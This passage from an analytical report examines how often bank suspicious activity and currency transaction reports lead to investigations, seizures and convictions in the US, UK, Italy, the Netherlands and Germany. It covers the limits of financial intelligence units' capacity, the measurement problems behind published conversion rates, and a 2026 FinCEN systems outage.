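The first number is the least informative because about 96% of the searches ran through systems inside the agencies, where one investigation can generate many searches. IRS-CI alone made 3.9 million. Anthony estimates that it opened about 2,631 investigations that year, or one for nearly every 1,500 searches, although some of the searches must have concerned older cases. A count of cases is harder to inflate. GAO found that law enforcement agencies with direct access searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, up 31% from 2014. That count leaves out searches of the copies that agencies hold themselves.

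The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) reports that, over the three years to fiscal 2025, an average of 88.6% of investigations recommended for prosecution had a main subject with a BSA filing. This figure is stronger because it counts each case once, and it is close to the figure of more than 87% that the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported a year earlier. By type of filing, 79.7% of main subjects had a SAR and 66.8% had a currency transaction report (CTR). In investigations that involved a seizure, the share with a filing was 95.9%. FinCEN adds that 98% of these prosecutions ended in conviction, with an average sentence of 42 months, but it gives no figures for cases without a filing, so we can't tell whether the filings made a difference.

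The FBI's shares are much lower.

| FBI programme | Active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR | Subjects named in SARs | SARs naming them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised crime and drugs | 47.6% | 1,353 | 2,173 |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% | 5,257 | 14,167 |
| Transnational organised crime | 32.8% | 581 | 1,166 |
| Public corruption | 27.4% | 848 | 1,990 |
| International terrorism | 15.1% | 279 | 636 |

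The average subject named in SARs appears in more than two of them, which fits the idea that a search can connect separate reports. The FBI also indicted 4,727 subjects tied to filings during the year, and courts convicted 2,795. FinCEN doesn't say how many people the FBI arrested in total, so we can't calculate what share the 5,957 arrests represent.

The prosecutions that agencies nominate for FinCEN's annual awards show how useful the database can be at its best. Investigators in the 37 nominated cases reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 firms, or about 437 per case. The cases led to 96 convictions and $1.1 billion in seizures. A large case may need hundreds of reports to map a network, so the ratio of one conviction for every 168 reports may understate their value. However, the agencies picked these cases to showcase their successes, and some of the reports that investigators reviewed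 may not have helped.

### A match does not prove that the report helped

Many people who have done nothing wrong also have filings about them. A restaurant that banks its cash takings, for example, can generate CTRs all year. IRS-CI tends to investigate people who have money or run businesses, and they are the people most likely to have a filing anyway.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 suspects, 886 have a filing. If 60% of similar people who have committed no crime also have one, about 600 of the suspects would have had one even without committing a crime. If only 10% of similar people have one, about 100 would. The 60% and 10% are invented, and the IRS's metrics include no comparison group from which to calculate the real figure.

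In the metrics, about 99% of IRS-CI's cases on false refund claims and similar fraud had a filing on the main subject, compared with only 63% of its employment tax cases. Employers can keep back payroll taxes without doing anything that looks odd to a bank, so 63% may be closer to the share of business owners in general who have a filing. It may also be too high, because some of these employers pay wages in cash to avoid the tax, which generates currency transaction reports.

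An investigation can also lead to a filing, for example when a court order prompts a bank to review a customer and file a SAR. *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), a report highly critical of the FBI, accuses the bureau of gaining access to financial information without legal process by pointing banks to people it found suspicious and encouraging the banks to file SARs. It is unclear how often this happens, but any such SAR would count as a match. The US figures don't separate filings made before a case opened from those made after, and separating them would be one of the easier improvements.

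Even an earlier report on the right person may add nothing to an investigation. Anthony compares the FBI's use of the database for names and addresses to using a phone book. The GAO survey suggests that investigators get more than that. Among those who used the reports in investigations, 92% at least occasionally found new information about a subject, 78% found assets that the government might seize or use to repay victims, and 61% found reports that helped them drop a suspect or narrow an inquiry. This last use saves work and may spare an innocent person an investigation, but arrest counts don't include it.

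These are investigators' own accounts of a service that they get for free and banks pay for. Anthony makes this objection to FinCEN's user survey, which about 1,400 people completed in fiscal 2025. The objection is stronger there because FinCEN surveyed people who already use its search tool, whereas GAO sampled staff at the six agencies whether or not they used the reports. Of FinCEN's respondents, 91% found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, 90% said it helped to identify new leads, and 86% said they had used it to open a new investigation or examination.

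FinCEN warns in a footnote that the results may be less useful because fewer than 80% of those it asked responded and it hasn't analysed how the others might differ. Seven of the eight answers also fall between 90% and 92%, so respondents may have been expressing general approval instead of thinking about each question.

The 86% can be consistent with the IRS tracing only 11.7% of its new cases to a filing, though Anthony also thinks they conflict. Most users could have opened at least one case from a report while most cases still began some other way. The low IRS figure is stronger evidence against Ficco's claim that the data is "often the first signal that something isn't right".

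### Why officials cannot show more

In 2021 Congress told the Justice Department to publish yearly statistics on the use of the reports, including how often they contributed to arrests and convictions. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), none of the agencies the department contacted provided those statistics, so the department's first annual report relied on descriptions and on numbers FinCEN already had. That report left out two agencies that do track some uses, because the department had no procedure for following up on its requests.

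The department replies that agencies use the reports in ways that make it hard to link any one report to an arrest. Investigators typically use them early, to develop leads and identify possible evidence, according to officials quoted in CU Collaborate's *GAO*, a news item on the audit. By the time of an arrest, the case rests on bank records and witnesses. Prosecutors may never learn that a SAR was involved, because SARs are confidential and investigators may pass on only the records that a SAR led them to. At the FBI, a central team searches the reports and sends out the results, so the agents may not know where a lead came from either.

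Secrecy is a good explanation for the missing data, and official counts probably do miss some real uses. But secrecy would also hide the fact that a database was useless. An agency could take a random sample of closed cases, find out when the investigator discovered each report, and ask what it changed. That would take a lot of work, but it wouldn't require a new computer system.

FinCEN can tell when agencies view or download a report from its database, so their use of the reports can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. In December 2019 it said that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs. But agencies accessed only about 5.4% of the CTRs filed between 2014 and 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), which summarises another GAO audit. CTRs are the largest part of the database, so this low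 rate weakens the case for the whole database as a store of future leads. The possibility that an unopened CTR might be useful one day doesn't do much to justify the database, because the same is true of almost any record about anyone.

### British assets and a tick-box

The UK comes closer to measuring whether the reports help. Investigators in England, Wales and Northern Ireland log the assets they freeze, seize or recover in the Joint Asset Recovery Database, which has a box to tick if a SAR of any kind helped. The Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025) gives its analysts' totals for the ticked cases in the year to March 2023.

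| Stage | SAR-assisted | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Assets denied (restrained, frozen or seized) | £230.4 million | 36% |
| Confiscation and forfeiture orders | £51.6 million | 18% |

The analysts also inferred that SARs had assisted with at least 73 convictions, because a court can make a confiscation order only against somebody it has convicted. But a SAR may have helped only after the trial, when investigators were looking for the money.

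The Home Office regards all these figures as underestimates. Officials often remove the source from SAR intelligence before passing it on, so the team that fills in the database may not know that a SAR contributed. Years can pass between a report and a seizure, and people forget. Staff are also unsure how much a SAR must help before they should tick the box.

All three explain why boxes go unticked, but a ticked box has a problem too. The Home Office accepts that the help probably varied greatly from case to case, so a SAR that revealed a hidden account and one that confirmed an address count the same. The £230.4 million is therefore a reasonable minimum for assets where a SAR played some part. It could still be well above the amount that investigators would have missed without one. (The UKFIU's total for DAMLs alone is higher, at £272.6 million, because it covers more kinds of action.)

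The contrast with the United States is still useful. The share is about a third of the assets denied when somebody has to state that a SAR assisted, but nearly nine cases in ten when a computer only has to find a filing on the main suspect. The two figures measure different things in different countries, but some of the gap is probably because a report can be on file without being used.

### Reports in Italian criminal cases

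Italy publishes enough data to follow reports through to the courts. Nazzari and Aziani (2025), in *From (Possible) Detection to Action*, combined official data from 2009 to 2021 and found that one SAR in 16 contributed relevant information to existing criminal proceedings, while one in 99 led to a new investigation. About 88% of the new proceedings concerned crimes other than money laundering, such as fraud, loansharking and tax evasion. Jensen and colleagues cite the study as a reason not to judge reports by laundering convictions alone.

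An earlier version, by Aziani and Nazzari (2023), in *What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?*, uses data to 2020 and sets out the stages. The Italian FIU adds information to the reports and sends them to the economic crime police, the Guardia di Finanza, and to the Anti-Mafia Investigative Directorate. The economic crime police analysed 882,185 of them over the 12 years and shelved almost half as irrelevant. Specialist units finished investigating 194,206, and these were the main results:

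| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Of no interest to the judicial authorities | 118,551 | 60.1% |
| Supported a criminal investigation already open | 47,505 | 24.1% |
| Judicial authorities asked which firm had filed the report | 15,594 | 7.9% |
| Led to new criminal proceedings | 7,712 | 3.9% |
| Showed an administrative offence, such as a large cash payment | 7,346 | 3.7% |

Reports helped existing investigations about six times as often as they started new ones, as the database view predicts. In this version, one in 19 reports helped an existing case. The figure reaches one in 16 only when new proceedings are included, so one in 19 may be safer. Both figures are better evidence than the American match rates, because someone in the justice system had to judge the information relevant to a case.

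Aziani and Nazzari offer another explanation for the gap. A bank may file a report because it learns that a customer is under investigation, which can't happen with a customer whom nobody suspects. Some of the 47,505 reports may therefore have resulted from police investigations instead of helping the police find anything.

An agency could publish very different rates of useful reports depending on what it counts as a match, as the Anti-Mafia Directorate's figures show. The Directorate checks every report it receives for people who have a record, are under investigation or have known links to organised crime. Of about 600,000 reports between 2015 and 2020, 27% had some connection to organised crime, 5% concerned people with a relevant record or under investigation, and 1.3% were connected to proceedings in the national anti-mafia databases.

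Italy's FIU also gets feedback from investigators, which American and British banks rarely receive. According to 9colonne's *Italy faces alarming money laundering threat*, it received nearly 48,000 positive responses from the Guardia di Finanza from 2023 to April 2025, and more than 84% of them concerned reports rated high or medium-high risk. The ratings may therefore identify the useful reports, although police probably also look harder at reports rated high-risk.

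The Italian data gives less support to the idea that extra reports do no harm. In 2012 the economic crime police analysed 17,245 reports, the fewest in any year, and judged 71% relevant. In 2017 they analysed 147,436, the most in any year, and judged 19% relevant. Part of the fall is a selection effect, since in 2012 they analysed only 28% of the reports sent to them and may have picked the most promising, while in 2017 they were also clearing a backlog. Aziani and Nazzari think that banks may have been raising false alarms, and also suggest that the number of reports may have grown faster than the police's capacity to deal with them.

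## The view that the authorities are the bottleneck

If Italian reports did outgrow the police's capacity to deal with them, the weak point may be the state rather than the banks. People who hold this view think the banks' reports are good enough, but that the authorities lack the staff, computer systems and feedback to use them. The figure they cite most comes from Europol, the EU's police agency, which found in 2017 that European authorities took only about 10% of reports any further. Anti-corruption groups such as Spotlight on Corruption argue that Britain spends too little on enforcing its economic crime laws. Many compliance officers also see the authorities as the weak point, partly because they file reports year after year and hear nothing back.

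On this view, a low conversion rate is weak evidence of whether banks' suspicions were right, because a report that nobody reads leads nowhere whatever its quality. The view can also explain bad reports. A bank that never learns which of its suspicions were useful has no way to improve, so understaffing at the financial intelligence unit (FIU) results in worse reports later. The Financial Action Task Force criticised the UK's FIU in 2018 for lacking people, technology and analytical capacity, and it had raised similar problems a decade earlier.

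A German fraud case gives the view some support. PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, a legal blog's analysis of the German FIU's figures, describes a credit card fraud, investigated as Operation Chargeback, that affected more than 4.3 million cardholders in 193 countries and cost over €300 million. The FIU analysed about 14 million transactions for the case. The scheme ran for years despite several hundred SARs, and the FIU's report doesn't explain why. However, the criminals had insiders at four German payment companies, so controls were compromised at some of the firms that should have reported the fraud. It is also unclear how specific the SARs were.

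### How an FIU chooses what to read

An FIU can't investigate every report, so it sorts them. The details vary between units, but the process is usually similar. Suppose the florist's shop is in Utrecht instead of Ohio, and her bank has reported the three wires.

1. Staff match the names in the report against police records. The florist isn't a suspect, but if one of the companies that paid her is, the report can go to the detectives on that case.
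2. Software or an analyst searches for words and patterns connected with the unit's priorities. The Dutch FIU organises its work into themes such as corruption, fraud and terrorist financing. It chooses them according to investigators' priorities, the national risk assessment and the Financial Action Task Force's priorities.
3. An analyst reads the reports that these searches find and adds information the bank didn't have, such as tax data, criminal records and reports from other banks.
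4. If the result looks like a crime, the unit sends a file to the police or another agency, which decides whether to investigate.

Most reports never reach the third step, where the FIU adds the most. In one case from FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026), three banks reported several dozen transactions by two healthcare companies, mainly because the companies withdrew so much cash. The FIU found that a liquidator had already established that two of the people involved had committed fraud, that one suspect had a long criminal record, and that the companies made remarkably high profits while reporting few labour costs. No single bank could have put these facts together from its own customer's account. The Netherlands Labour Authority then arrested several people on suspicion of laundering more than €1 million.

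A report that nobody selects stays in the database unless a later report or police inquiry leads someone to it. This doesn't clear the customer, and the bank has to decide for itself whether to keep her. If the odd payments continue, the bank may file again, adding another report to the database.

### Who gets to read the reports

In the United States, investigators at hundreds of agencies search the reports themselves, so the size of FinCEN's staff doesn't limit how many reports get read. Much of FinCEN's job is to keep the filing and search systems running. The Treasury Department's *Treasury FinCEN Lapse Plan* provides for staff to maintain these systems for law enforcement and intelligence agencies even when Congress fails to fund the government. The bottleneck is therefore in the agencies that search the reports. No particular person has to read a particular report, though the teams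 that review new SARs in each judicial district reduce that problem.

The UK also pools its reports for police forces to search, but the UKFIU reviews some of them centrally. The unit has good reason to handle DAMLs before ordinary SARs, because only DAMLs have a deadline for refusal, and about 230 of them arrive each working day.

The Dutch system is more centralised. Firms send the FIU "unusual" transactions, and the police receive only those that the FIU declares suspicious. If nobody at the FIU picks a report, a detective can't find it with a search. The government chose the word "unusual" deliberately, according to *OT/VT-narratief* (2024), a paper that the FEC, a partnership of Dutch authorities, commissioned to explain the system. Lawmakers considered it the police's job to judge what was suspicious, and thought a bank that used the word would be labelling its customer a criminal in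 advance.

Dutch firms report on two grounds. Objective indicators are fixed thresholds, so a card company must report any payment above €15,000, whether or not it suspects the customer. The subjective indicator covers transactions the firm finds suspicious. In 2025 the objective indicators produced 60% of reports.

| Year | Unusual transactions reported | Declared suspicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
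| 2023 | 2,334,167 | 180,578 | 7.7% |
| 2024 | 3,484,373 | 118,408 | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 3,055,362 | 92,043 | 3.0% |

The latest share of 3.0% understates how much of the relevant material the FIU uses. In 2025, 51% of the reported transactions had no direct Dutch link, such as a German shopper's payment to an Italian website through a Dutch payment company. The FIU passes such reports to the countries concerned. If it declared none of them suspicious, the share for transactions with a Dutch link would be about 6%. The Dutch figures also count transactions rather than reports in the American sense. One bank may report a fraud as a single entry of €100,000, while another lists the same fraud as 100 payments of €1,000.

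Officials caused part of the rise in 2024. DNB told credit card companies to report all fraud, retrospectively where necessary. The companies' reports went from 10,771 in 2023 to more than 420,000 in 2024, then fell to about 191,000. One instruction from a supervisor can therefore add 400,000 reports in a year, which can overload the system even if banks don't report defensively.

More reports can explain why the percentage fell, but not why the number of suspicious transactions halved in two years, from 180,578 in FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* to 92,043. The unit attributes the latest drop partly to payment companies sending fewer reports with a Dutch connection and to changes in EU law that cut reporting by cryptocurrency firms. It also says that experienced investigators had left, new ones needed training, and staff had to spend time testing new software. These last three reasons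 support the bottleneck view. Transactions that the unit declared suspicious after its own investigations fell from 61,410 to 37,545, but the number of files, each of which can hold from one transaction to thousands, fell by only 15%.

Where the files came from matters as much as how many there were:

| Origin of the file, 2025 | Files | Suspicious transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Match with someone already a police suspect | 12,143 | 47,047 |
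| The FIU's own investigations | 2,537 | 37,545 |
| Requests from investigators on an open case | 388 | 7,451 |

About four in five files concerned people the police already suspected. FIU-the Netherlands says these files often reveal assets or associates the detectives didn't know about, which is the same benefit American agencies claim for their database. New suspects are more likely to come from the unit's own investigations, which take far more work per file.

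### Too few readers

FIU-the Netherlands had the equivalent of 114 full-time staff at the end of 2025, plus 10 from outside, against a planned 128.5. That is about 26,800 reported transactions for each of the 114. FinCEN has roughly 300 employees, so its 4.8 million SARs come to about 16,000 each. Both staff counts include managers, lawyers and technicians. If half the staff were analysts, an assumption for illustration, each analyst would have about 53,600 reported transactions in the Netherlands and 32,000 SARs at FinCEN.

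These ratios are hard to compare because FinCEN expects other agencies to do much of the reading and the Dutch unit counts transactions rather than reports. The number of people needed to read everything once may be a more useful measure. The table assumes ten minutes per report and 1,500 working hours per person a year.

| Country | Reports in latest year | Full-time readers needed |
|---|---|---|
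| United States | 4.8 million SARs | 533 |
| Netherlands | 3.06 million unusual transactions | 340 |
| United Kingdom | 866,616 SARs | 96 |
| Germany | 374,693 SARs | 42 |

Neither FinCEN nor the Dutch FIU could read every report even if its whole staff did nothing else. At FinCEN's old estimate of half an hour to three hours to complete a SAR, American firms need the equivalent of 1,600 to 9,600 full-time staff just to fill in the forms, which suggests that the United States puts much more work into writing reports than into reading them.

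Ten minutes is enough only for a first look at a report. Someone then has to check tax records, ask banks for documents and persuade a police force to take the case. The Dutch unit produced 2,537 files from its own investigations, or 22 per member of staff for the year, alongside its other work. Software can now do much of the first reading, so trained investigators are probably the scarcer resource, both in FIUs and in the police. The UK has tried to fund more of them through an economic crime levy on larger regulated firms.

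### The German backlog

In Germany, the backlog of reports became a political scandal. The FIU moved from the federal criminal police to the customs service in 2017 and struggled to keep up from the start. By December 2022 more than 100,000 reports were waiting, and the head of the unit left his post. In 2023 parliament changed the law so that the FIU could concentrate on the highest-risk reports instead of giving each one the same attention.

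The newest German figures are consistent with a unit that is still short of capacity. According to PayTechLaw, the FIU received 374,693 SARs in 2025, up 41% on the year before, but the number of analyses it passed to other authorities fell by 24%, to 67,024. That is one analysis for every 5.6 SARs, compared with one for every three in 2024. (An analysis can draw on several SARs, so this isn't the share that the unit used.)

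The FIU presents the fall as a choice, saying that it now puts more work into riskier cases, which should give the police better intelligence. It can point to a record 106 cases in which it temporarily stopped a suspicious payment, up from 50, although more than half began with information from foreign authorities. The stopped payments were worth €751.8 million, but one case accounted for €585 million of that.

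If the FIU is right, fewer analyses may be an improvement. PayTechLaw points out that the unit publishes little evidence of how much its analyses contribute to successful prosecutions, and nothing about delays or a lack of capacity. The lower number could therefore reflect either better selection or a unit that has fallen behind.

### A common European form

Europe's FIUs also have to read one another's reports. The Dutch unit received about 146,000 from foreign units in 2025, of which 133,638 came from Italy. Reporting rules and forms differ by country, which makes it harder to match a payment leaving Milan with the same payment arriving in Rotterdam.

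The EU has given this problem to its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which began work in Frankfurt in 2025. The regulation that will apply from 2027 requires AMLA to draft a standard format for reports and send it to the European Commission by July 2026. In 2025 a working group that included FIU-the Netherlands was specifying the reports' content and layout. The standard will bind firms only after the Commission adopts it.

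AMLA will also organise joint analyses, in which staff from several national units work together on a cross-border case. These could help most with schemes like Operation Chargeback, where each country sees a small part of the money. But the analysts will come from national units that are already short of analysts. The Dutch unit expects the whole EU package to make "significant demands" on it, and from 2026 it is sending one person to AMLA permanently.

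The package will require Dutch firms to start deciding for themselves whether a transaction is suspicious, as the consultancy Projective Group explains in its *EU-AML Framework alert* (2025). This may reduce the number of reports, but it also makes banks responsible for a judgement that Dutch lawmakers had wanted to leave to officials. A nervous bank could report almost everything as suspicious.

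National authorities will also have to share statistics on what investigators do with the files they receive. After criticism from the country's Court of Audit and the Financial Action Task Force, the Dutch FIU has already begun working with the police, prosecutors and tax investigators to improve how they use its files. Investigators now receive an automatic notice when a file is linked to one of their open cases, which suggests that some files had previously reached the right agency but not the detective working on the case.

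### When American filing stopped

Collecting millions of reports through one agency also creates a single point of failure. On 18 November 2026, American firms that file in bulk found that their automated submissions to FinCEN no longer went through. FinCEN posted a notice about the disruption two days later. On 24 November it announced that it was investigating "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" and had taken some systems offline (Constantin 2026, *FinCEN hack*). FinCEN has not said whether the intrusion caused the filing problems.

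The same day, FinCEN issued an order giving firms that used the bulk service until 30 December to file reports due between 18 November and 29 December. On 25 November, the four federal agencies that supervise banks and credit unions promised in a joint statement not to cite or penalise firms for reports that the disruption made late, within the limits of FinCEN's order (Newsroom America, *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures*, 2026). Banks still have to monitor transactions while the relief lasts.

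A SAR due on 18 November can therefore arrive 42 days late. Banks normally have 30 days from detection to file, so FinCEN may receive the report 72 days after the bank noticed the activity, or 102 days if the bank had no suspect to name. The delay hardly matters to a detective searching for an old address, but it matters a lot if the money is still moving. FinCEN kept a telephone hotline open for firms with urgent information for law enforcement, according to Otto (2026), in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*.

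After FinCEN took systems offline because of a cybersecurity incident, a spokesperson said investigators had found no evidence of a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act database itself (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). A breach of that database would have been more serious, because so much depends on keeping the reports secret.

### Reports with nothing in them

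Critics of the bottleneck view reply that hiring more analysts would waste money if the reports contain little information. If a bank files only to protect itself and writes a vague sentence about unusual activity, an analyst will learn little even from reading it carefully.

The Dutch figures let us test this, because threshold reports are about as close to empty as reports get. FIU-the Netherlands says that they usually contain little context and often give an analyst no direct starting point. They made up 60% of the reports in 2025 but only about 13% of the transactions that the unit declared suspicious. On those shares, the FIU declared suspicious about one in 15 of the transactions that firms had reported on suspicion, and about one in 150 of those they had reported because of a threshold. (Some of the suspicious transactions may come from reports made in earlier years, so the ratios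 are approximate.)

This tenfold difference supports the critics, but some of it may reflect how the unit works, since analysts naturally choose reports that give a reason. Matches with police suspects are a better check because they depend much less on what the bank wrote. Even among these matches, 88% of the suspicious transactions came from reports that firms had made on suspicion, so firms may be good at noticing the right people. Geography could also explain the difference. Payment companies report mostly on thresholds, and 90% of their transactions have no link to the Netherlands, so the people involved are unlikely to be in Dutch police records.

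Reports with little detail can still be useful when the FIU has other data to add. In the healthcare case, the banks had noticed little more than cash withdrawals and odd purchases. Even the threshold reports help in cases already open, for example by showing what a suspect has bought. Additional analysts can use a report that gives a name, an account number and an amount, but they can't do much with one whose details are missing or wrong.

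Authorities can catch missing details when a report arrives. Since 1 March 2026, German firms have had to complete mandatory fields, such as the transaction's identifier on the blockchain (a cryptocurrency's public ledger) in a crypto case, and the system rejects reports that leave them blank. This takes the FIU little work once the software is running. But to get a bank to explain its suspicion well, somebody has to tell it what was wrong with its last report.

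The Dutch unit tried to do this with payment fraud. It issued instructions to banks for reporting common scams in a standard way, but giving feedback on the quality of their reports took more resources than it had expected. In 2025 it focused mainly on that feedback and put off much of the analysis until 2026. An FIU with too few people has to choose between analysing the reports it receives and helping to improve future ones, and most units have chosen to give little help.

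## What share of reports leads to enforcement

People who argue about SARs usually quote a conversion rate, the share of reports that lead to a particular result. Published rates range from 0.006% to about 10%. They could all be roughly right because they count different results over different sets of reports.

| Where and when | Result | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2006–2014 | Authorities investigated the report further | Reports received | About 10% |
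| Italy, 2009–2020 | The report helped an open criminal investigation | SARs the economic crime police analysed | 5% |
| Large US banks, 2017 | Law enforcement followed up with the bank | SARs at the median bank that keeps track | 4% |
| Netherlands, 2025 | The FIU declared the transaction suspicious | Transactions reported | 3.0% |
| Italy, 2009–2020 | The report led to new criminal proceedings | SARs the economic crime police analysed | 0.9% |
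| US, fiscal 2025 | The SAR named the subject of an FBI investigation | SARs filed | 0.4% |
| US, fiscal 2025 | The SAR started an IRS-CI investigation | SARs filed | 0.006% |

The share depends heavily on the denominator, as the Italian rows show. The reports that led to new proceedings are 0.9% of those that the economic crime police analysed, but 3.9% of those that specialist units finished investigating.

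Most of the rates divide one year's results by the same year's reports, although those reports mostly had nothing to do with those results. For example, a SAR that an American bank files in late September counts towards the fiscal year that ends a few days later, but a detective may not find it for years.

### Europol's 10%

Europol's figure uses EU data for 2006 to 2014 and doesn't count arrests or seizures. National authorities probably differed in what they counted as investigating a report further, since some FIUs do a lot of investigating themselves and others mostly pass reports on.

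More than 65% of the 2014 reports came from the UK and the Netherlands, so national rates could differ greatly from the average. Suppose these two countries filed 65% of the reports and authorities investigated 10% of all reports. If the other countries investigated 25% of their reports, the UK and the Netherlands investigated about 2% of theirs. If the other countries investigated only 5%, the British and Dutch rate was about 13%.

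The figure is also out of date. The UK has left the EU, and the Dutch FIU alone now receives several times as many reports as the whole EU did in 2014, when the total was under a million. A new EU average would depend heavily on how many card payments Dutch companies reported in the year measured. In the trade press, AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025) wrongly describes the Dutch total for 2024 as suspicious transaction reports, though firms had reported the transactions only as unusual.

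No newer EU-wide rate seems to exist. The Dutch and Italian figures are better evidence, because it is at least clear what they count.

### The 4% that banks report

American bankers prefer a figure from *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey of 19 banks, which also counted their alerts. The banks had between about $50 billion and more than $500 billion in assets. Those that record law enforcement inquiries reported that a median of 4% of their SARs had led to one.

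The Bank Policy Institute later simplified this in an article explaining SARs, writing that banks had filed more than 640,000 SARs in 2017 and that "only about 4 percent of those SARs" led to any follow-up. Multiplying the two figures gives about 25,600 SARs, but nobody counted them. The 640,000 came from all 19 banks, while the 4% is a median across only the banks that track inquiries, so it gives small and very large banks equal weight.

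The median follow-up rate among banks can differ from the share of all SARs that law enforcement follows up on. Suppose one bank files 300,000 SARs and law enforcement follows up on 1% of them, a second files 50,000 with a 4% rate, and a third files 20,000 with a 10% rate. The median rate is 4%, but investigators followed up on only 7,000 of the 370,000 SARs, or 1.9%. If the largest bank had the 10% rate and the smallest the 1% rate, the median would still be 4%, but the overall rate would be 8.7%.

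The survey includes two other figures that bear on the rate:

- Of about 2.36 million customers whom the banks rated high-risk, a median of roughly 6% had a SAR filed on them, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%. Dividing one by the other gives about one reported customer in 20, close to the 4%.
- Law enforcement followed up on 3,545 SARs about structuring, which means splitting cash deposits to stay below the CTR threshold. Structuring produced 18% of alerts at the banks that sorted alerts by type. If it also produced 18% of all 640,000 SARs, the follow-up rate was about 3%. The real rate was probably higher, because some banks didn't sort their alerts and so may be missing from the 3,545.

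If an FBI agent gets an address from a SAR and never contacts the bank, the bank has no record that the SAR was used. An agent may also contact a bank about a customer he was already investigating, in which case the SAR may have played no part. The survey took place in 2018, so it can't include inquiries that came years later.

The 4% is a fair guide to how often a large American bank heard from investigators soon after filing a SAR. It doesn't measure how often investigators used SARs, which could be higher or lower. It still supports the complaint about lack of feedback, since a typical bank in the survey heard nothing about 24 of every 25 SARs.

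### Reworking the Cato figure

The lowest rate in circulation comes from Anthony at the Cato Institute, who set 275 investigations against 28.7 million reports. FinCEN doesn't publish the number of IRS-CI investigations that began with a report, so he had to work it out from percentages. The calculation goes like this:

1. Start with the number of investigations that IRS-CI opened in fiscal 2025.
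2. Take 11.7% of them, the share that began with any Bank Secrecy Act report.
3. Take 89.3% of the result, the share of those that began with a SAR.

Another 9.2% of the cases in step 2 began with a CTR and 1.5% with a Form 8300, on which shops and other businesses report large cash payments. The three shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the 11.7%. Anthony misread this when he wrote that SARs started 11.7% of all the investigations and CTRs 9.2%.

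His headline number has a different problem. The IRS data series he relied on had not yet reached 2025, so he averaged earlier years to estimate that IRS-CI opened 2,631 investigations. On that estimate, about 308 began with some kind of report and 275 with a SAR. He then compared the 275 with all 28.7 million reports, most of which were CTRs. He should have compared 308 with 28.7 million reports, or 275 with 4.8 million SARs.

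IRS Criminal Investigation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives an official count of 2,792 new investigations, so the estimate is no longer necessary.

| | Anthony's estimate | Official count |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 2,631 | 2,792 |
| Began with any report | 308 | 327 |
| Began with a SAR | 275 | 292 |
| SARs filed for each one that began with a SAR | 17,500 | 16,500 |

Counting all reports on both sides of the ratio, IRS-CI opened one investigation for about every 88,000 reports, compared with one for every 104,000 in Anthony's version. The corrections make little difference to his argument, because either rate reflects poorly on the system.

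The combined ratio understates how often SARs start investigations because it includes CTRs. CTRs started about 30 investigations, or one for every 715,000 filed, so a SAR was more than 40 times as likely as a CTR to start one. One would expect this difference if banks' suspicions are worth something.

The official count is uncertain because the IRS percentages may be based on fewer than 2,792 investigations. The IRS reports that the main subject had a CTR in 66.8% of new investigations, and it also mentions a group of 1,710 investigations that appears to be the same set. If so, the percentages are based on about 2,560 investigations, and about 267 of those began with a SAR, or one for every 18,000 SARs. A range of one investigation per 16,500 to 18,000 SARs is safer than either figure alone.

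The share of investigations that begin with a suspicious activity report has also fallen. It was 13% in fiscal 2020 and 2021, according to GAO's 2022 report.

### Why one agency's new cases are a minimum

IRS-CI has roughly 2,000 special agents and is one of hundreds of agencies that can search FinCEN's database. It stands out mainly because it counts the cases that begin with a report and publishes the share, which the FBI doesn't do. Anthony notes that FinCEN's latest review gives no such number for the FBI and omits Homeland Security's investigations, which earlier reviews had included. He suspects that the numbers were bad or that the FBI refused to provide them, though the FBI may never have recorded them. Local police can also open cases from SARs, but nobody counts those nationally.

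The 292 also leaves out every report that helped an existing case. In Italy, reports helped existing cases about six times as often as they started new ones.

If American SARs led to new cases at the Italian rate of 0.9%, agencies would have opened about 42,000 investigations because of SARs in fiscal 2025, more than 140 times the number at IRS-CI. That seems unlikely, even with hundreds of agencies searching them. A reasonable guess is that the share of US SARs that start a case is well above the minimum of 0.006% and below 1%.

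Not every new investigation ends in a conviction, so the share of reports that lead to convictions could be lower than 0.006%. GAO reported in 2024 that courts had sentenced 267 defendants in fiscal 2022 in IRS-CI cases that began with a Bank Secrecy Act report. Firms filed 4.3 million SARs that year, or about 16,000 for every defendant sentenced. But investigations and trials take years, so many of the reports behind those sentences must have been older. Using GAO's figure of 2.3 million SARs for 2019 nearly doubles the rate, to one defendant for every 8,600 SARs. Part of the gap between the two SAR totals may come from differences in counting, which also affect the calendar-year totals.

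Figures in the same report set a rough maximum on the share of SARs that lead to federal money laundering convictions. Federal courts found 971 defendants guilty in cases with money laundering-related charges in fiscal 2022. Even if a separate SAR had started every one of those cases, that would be one conviction for every 4,400 SARs filed that year. The count omits state cases and anyone whom prosecutors charged only with the underlying crime, such as drug trafficking.

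### Counting reports instead of cases

Anthony's ratio divides cases by reports, which works as a conversion rate only if each case uses one report, and cases often use many. Officials in the Justice Department's Criminal Division told GAO that one report leads to others, so they may review more than 100 for one investigation, and that only some are useful.

The 37 cases nominated for FinCEN's awards involved about 437 reports each. Dividing cases by reports gives a rate of 0.2%, even though someone looked at every one of those reports and all the cases ended in successful prosecutions. If the rate is this low for the system's best cases, it will make the rest look ineffective whether or not they are.

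Counting reports instead gives much higher figures. About 2,474 of IRS-CI's new investigations (88.6%) had a filing on the main subject. The table shows how many reports those investigations would account for under different assumptions.

| Reports per investigation | Total reports | Share of the 28.7 million filed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,474 | 0.009% |
| 100, as in the Criminal Division's example | 247,400 | 0.9% |
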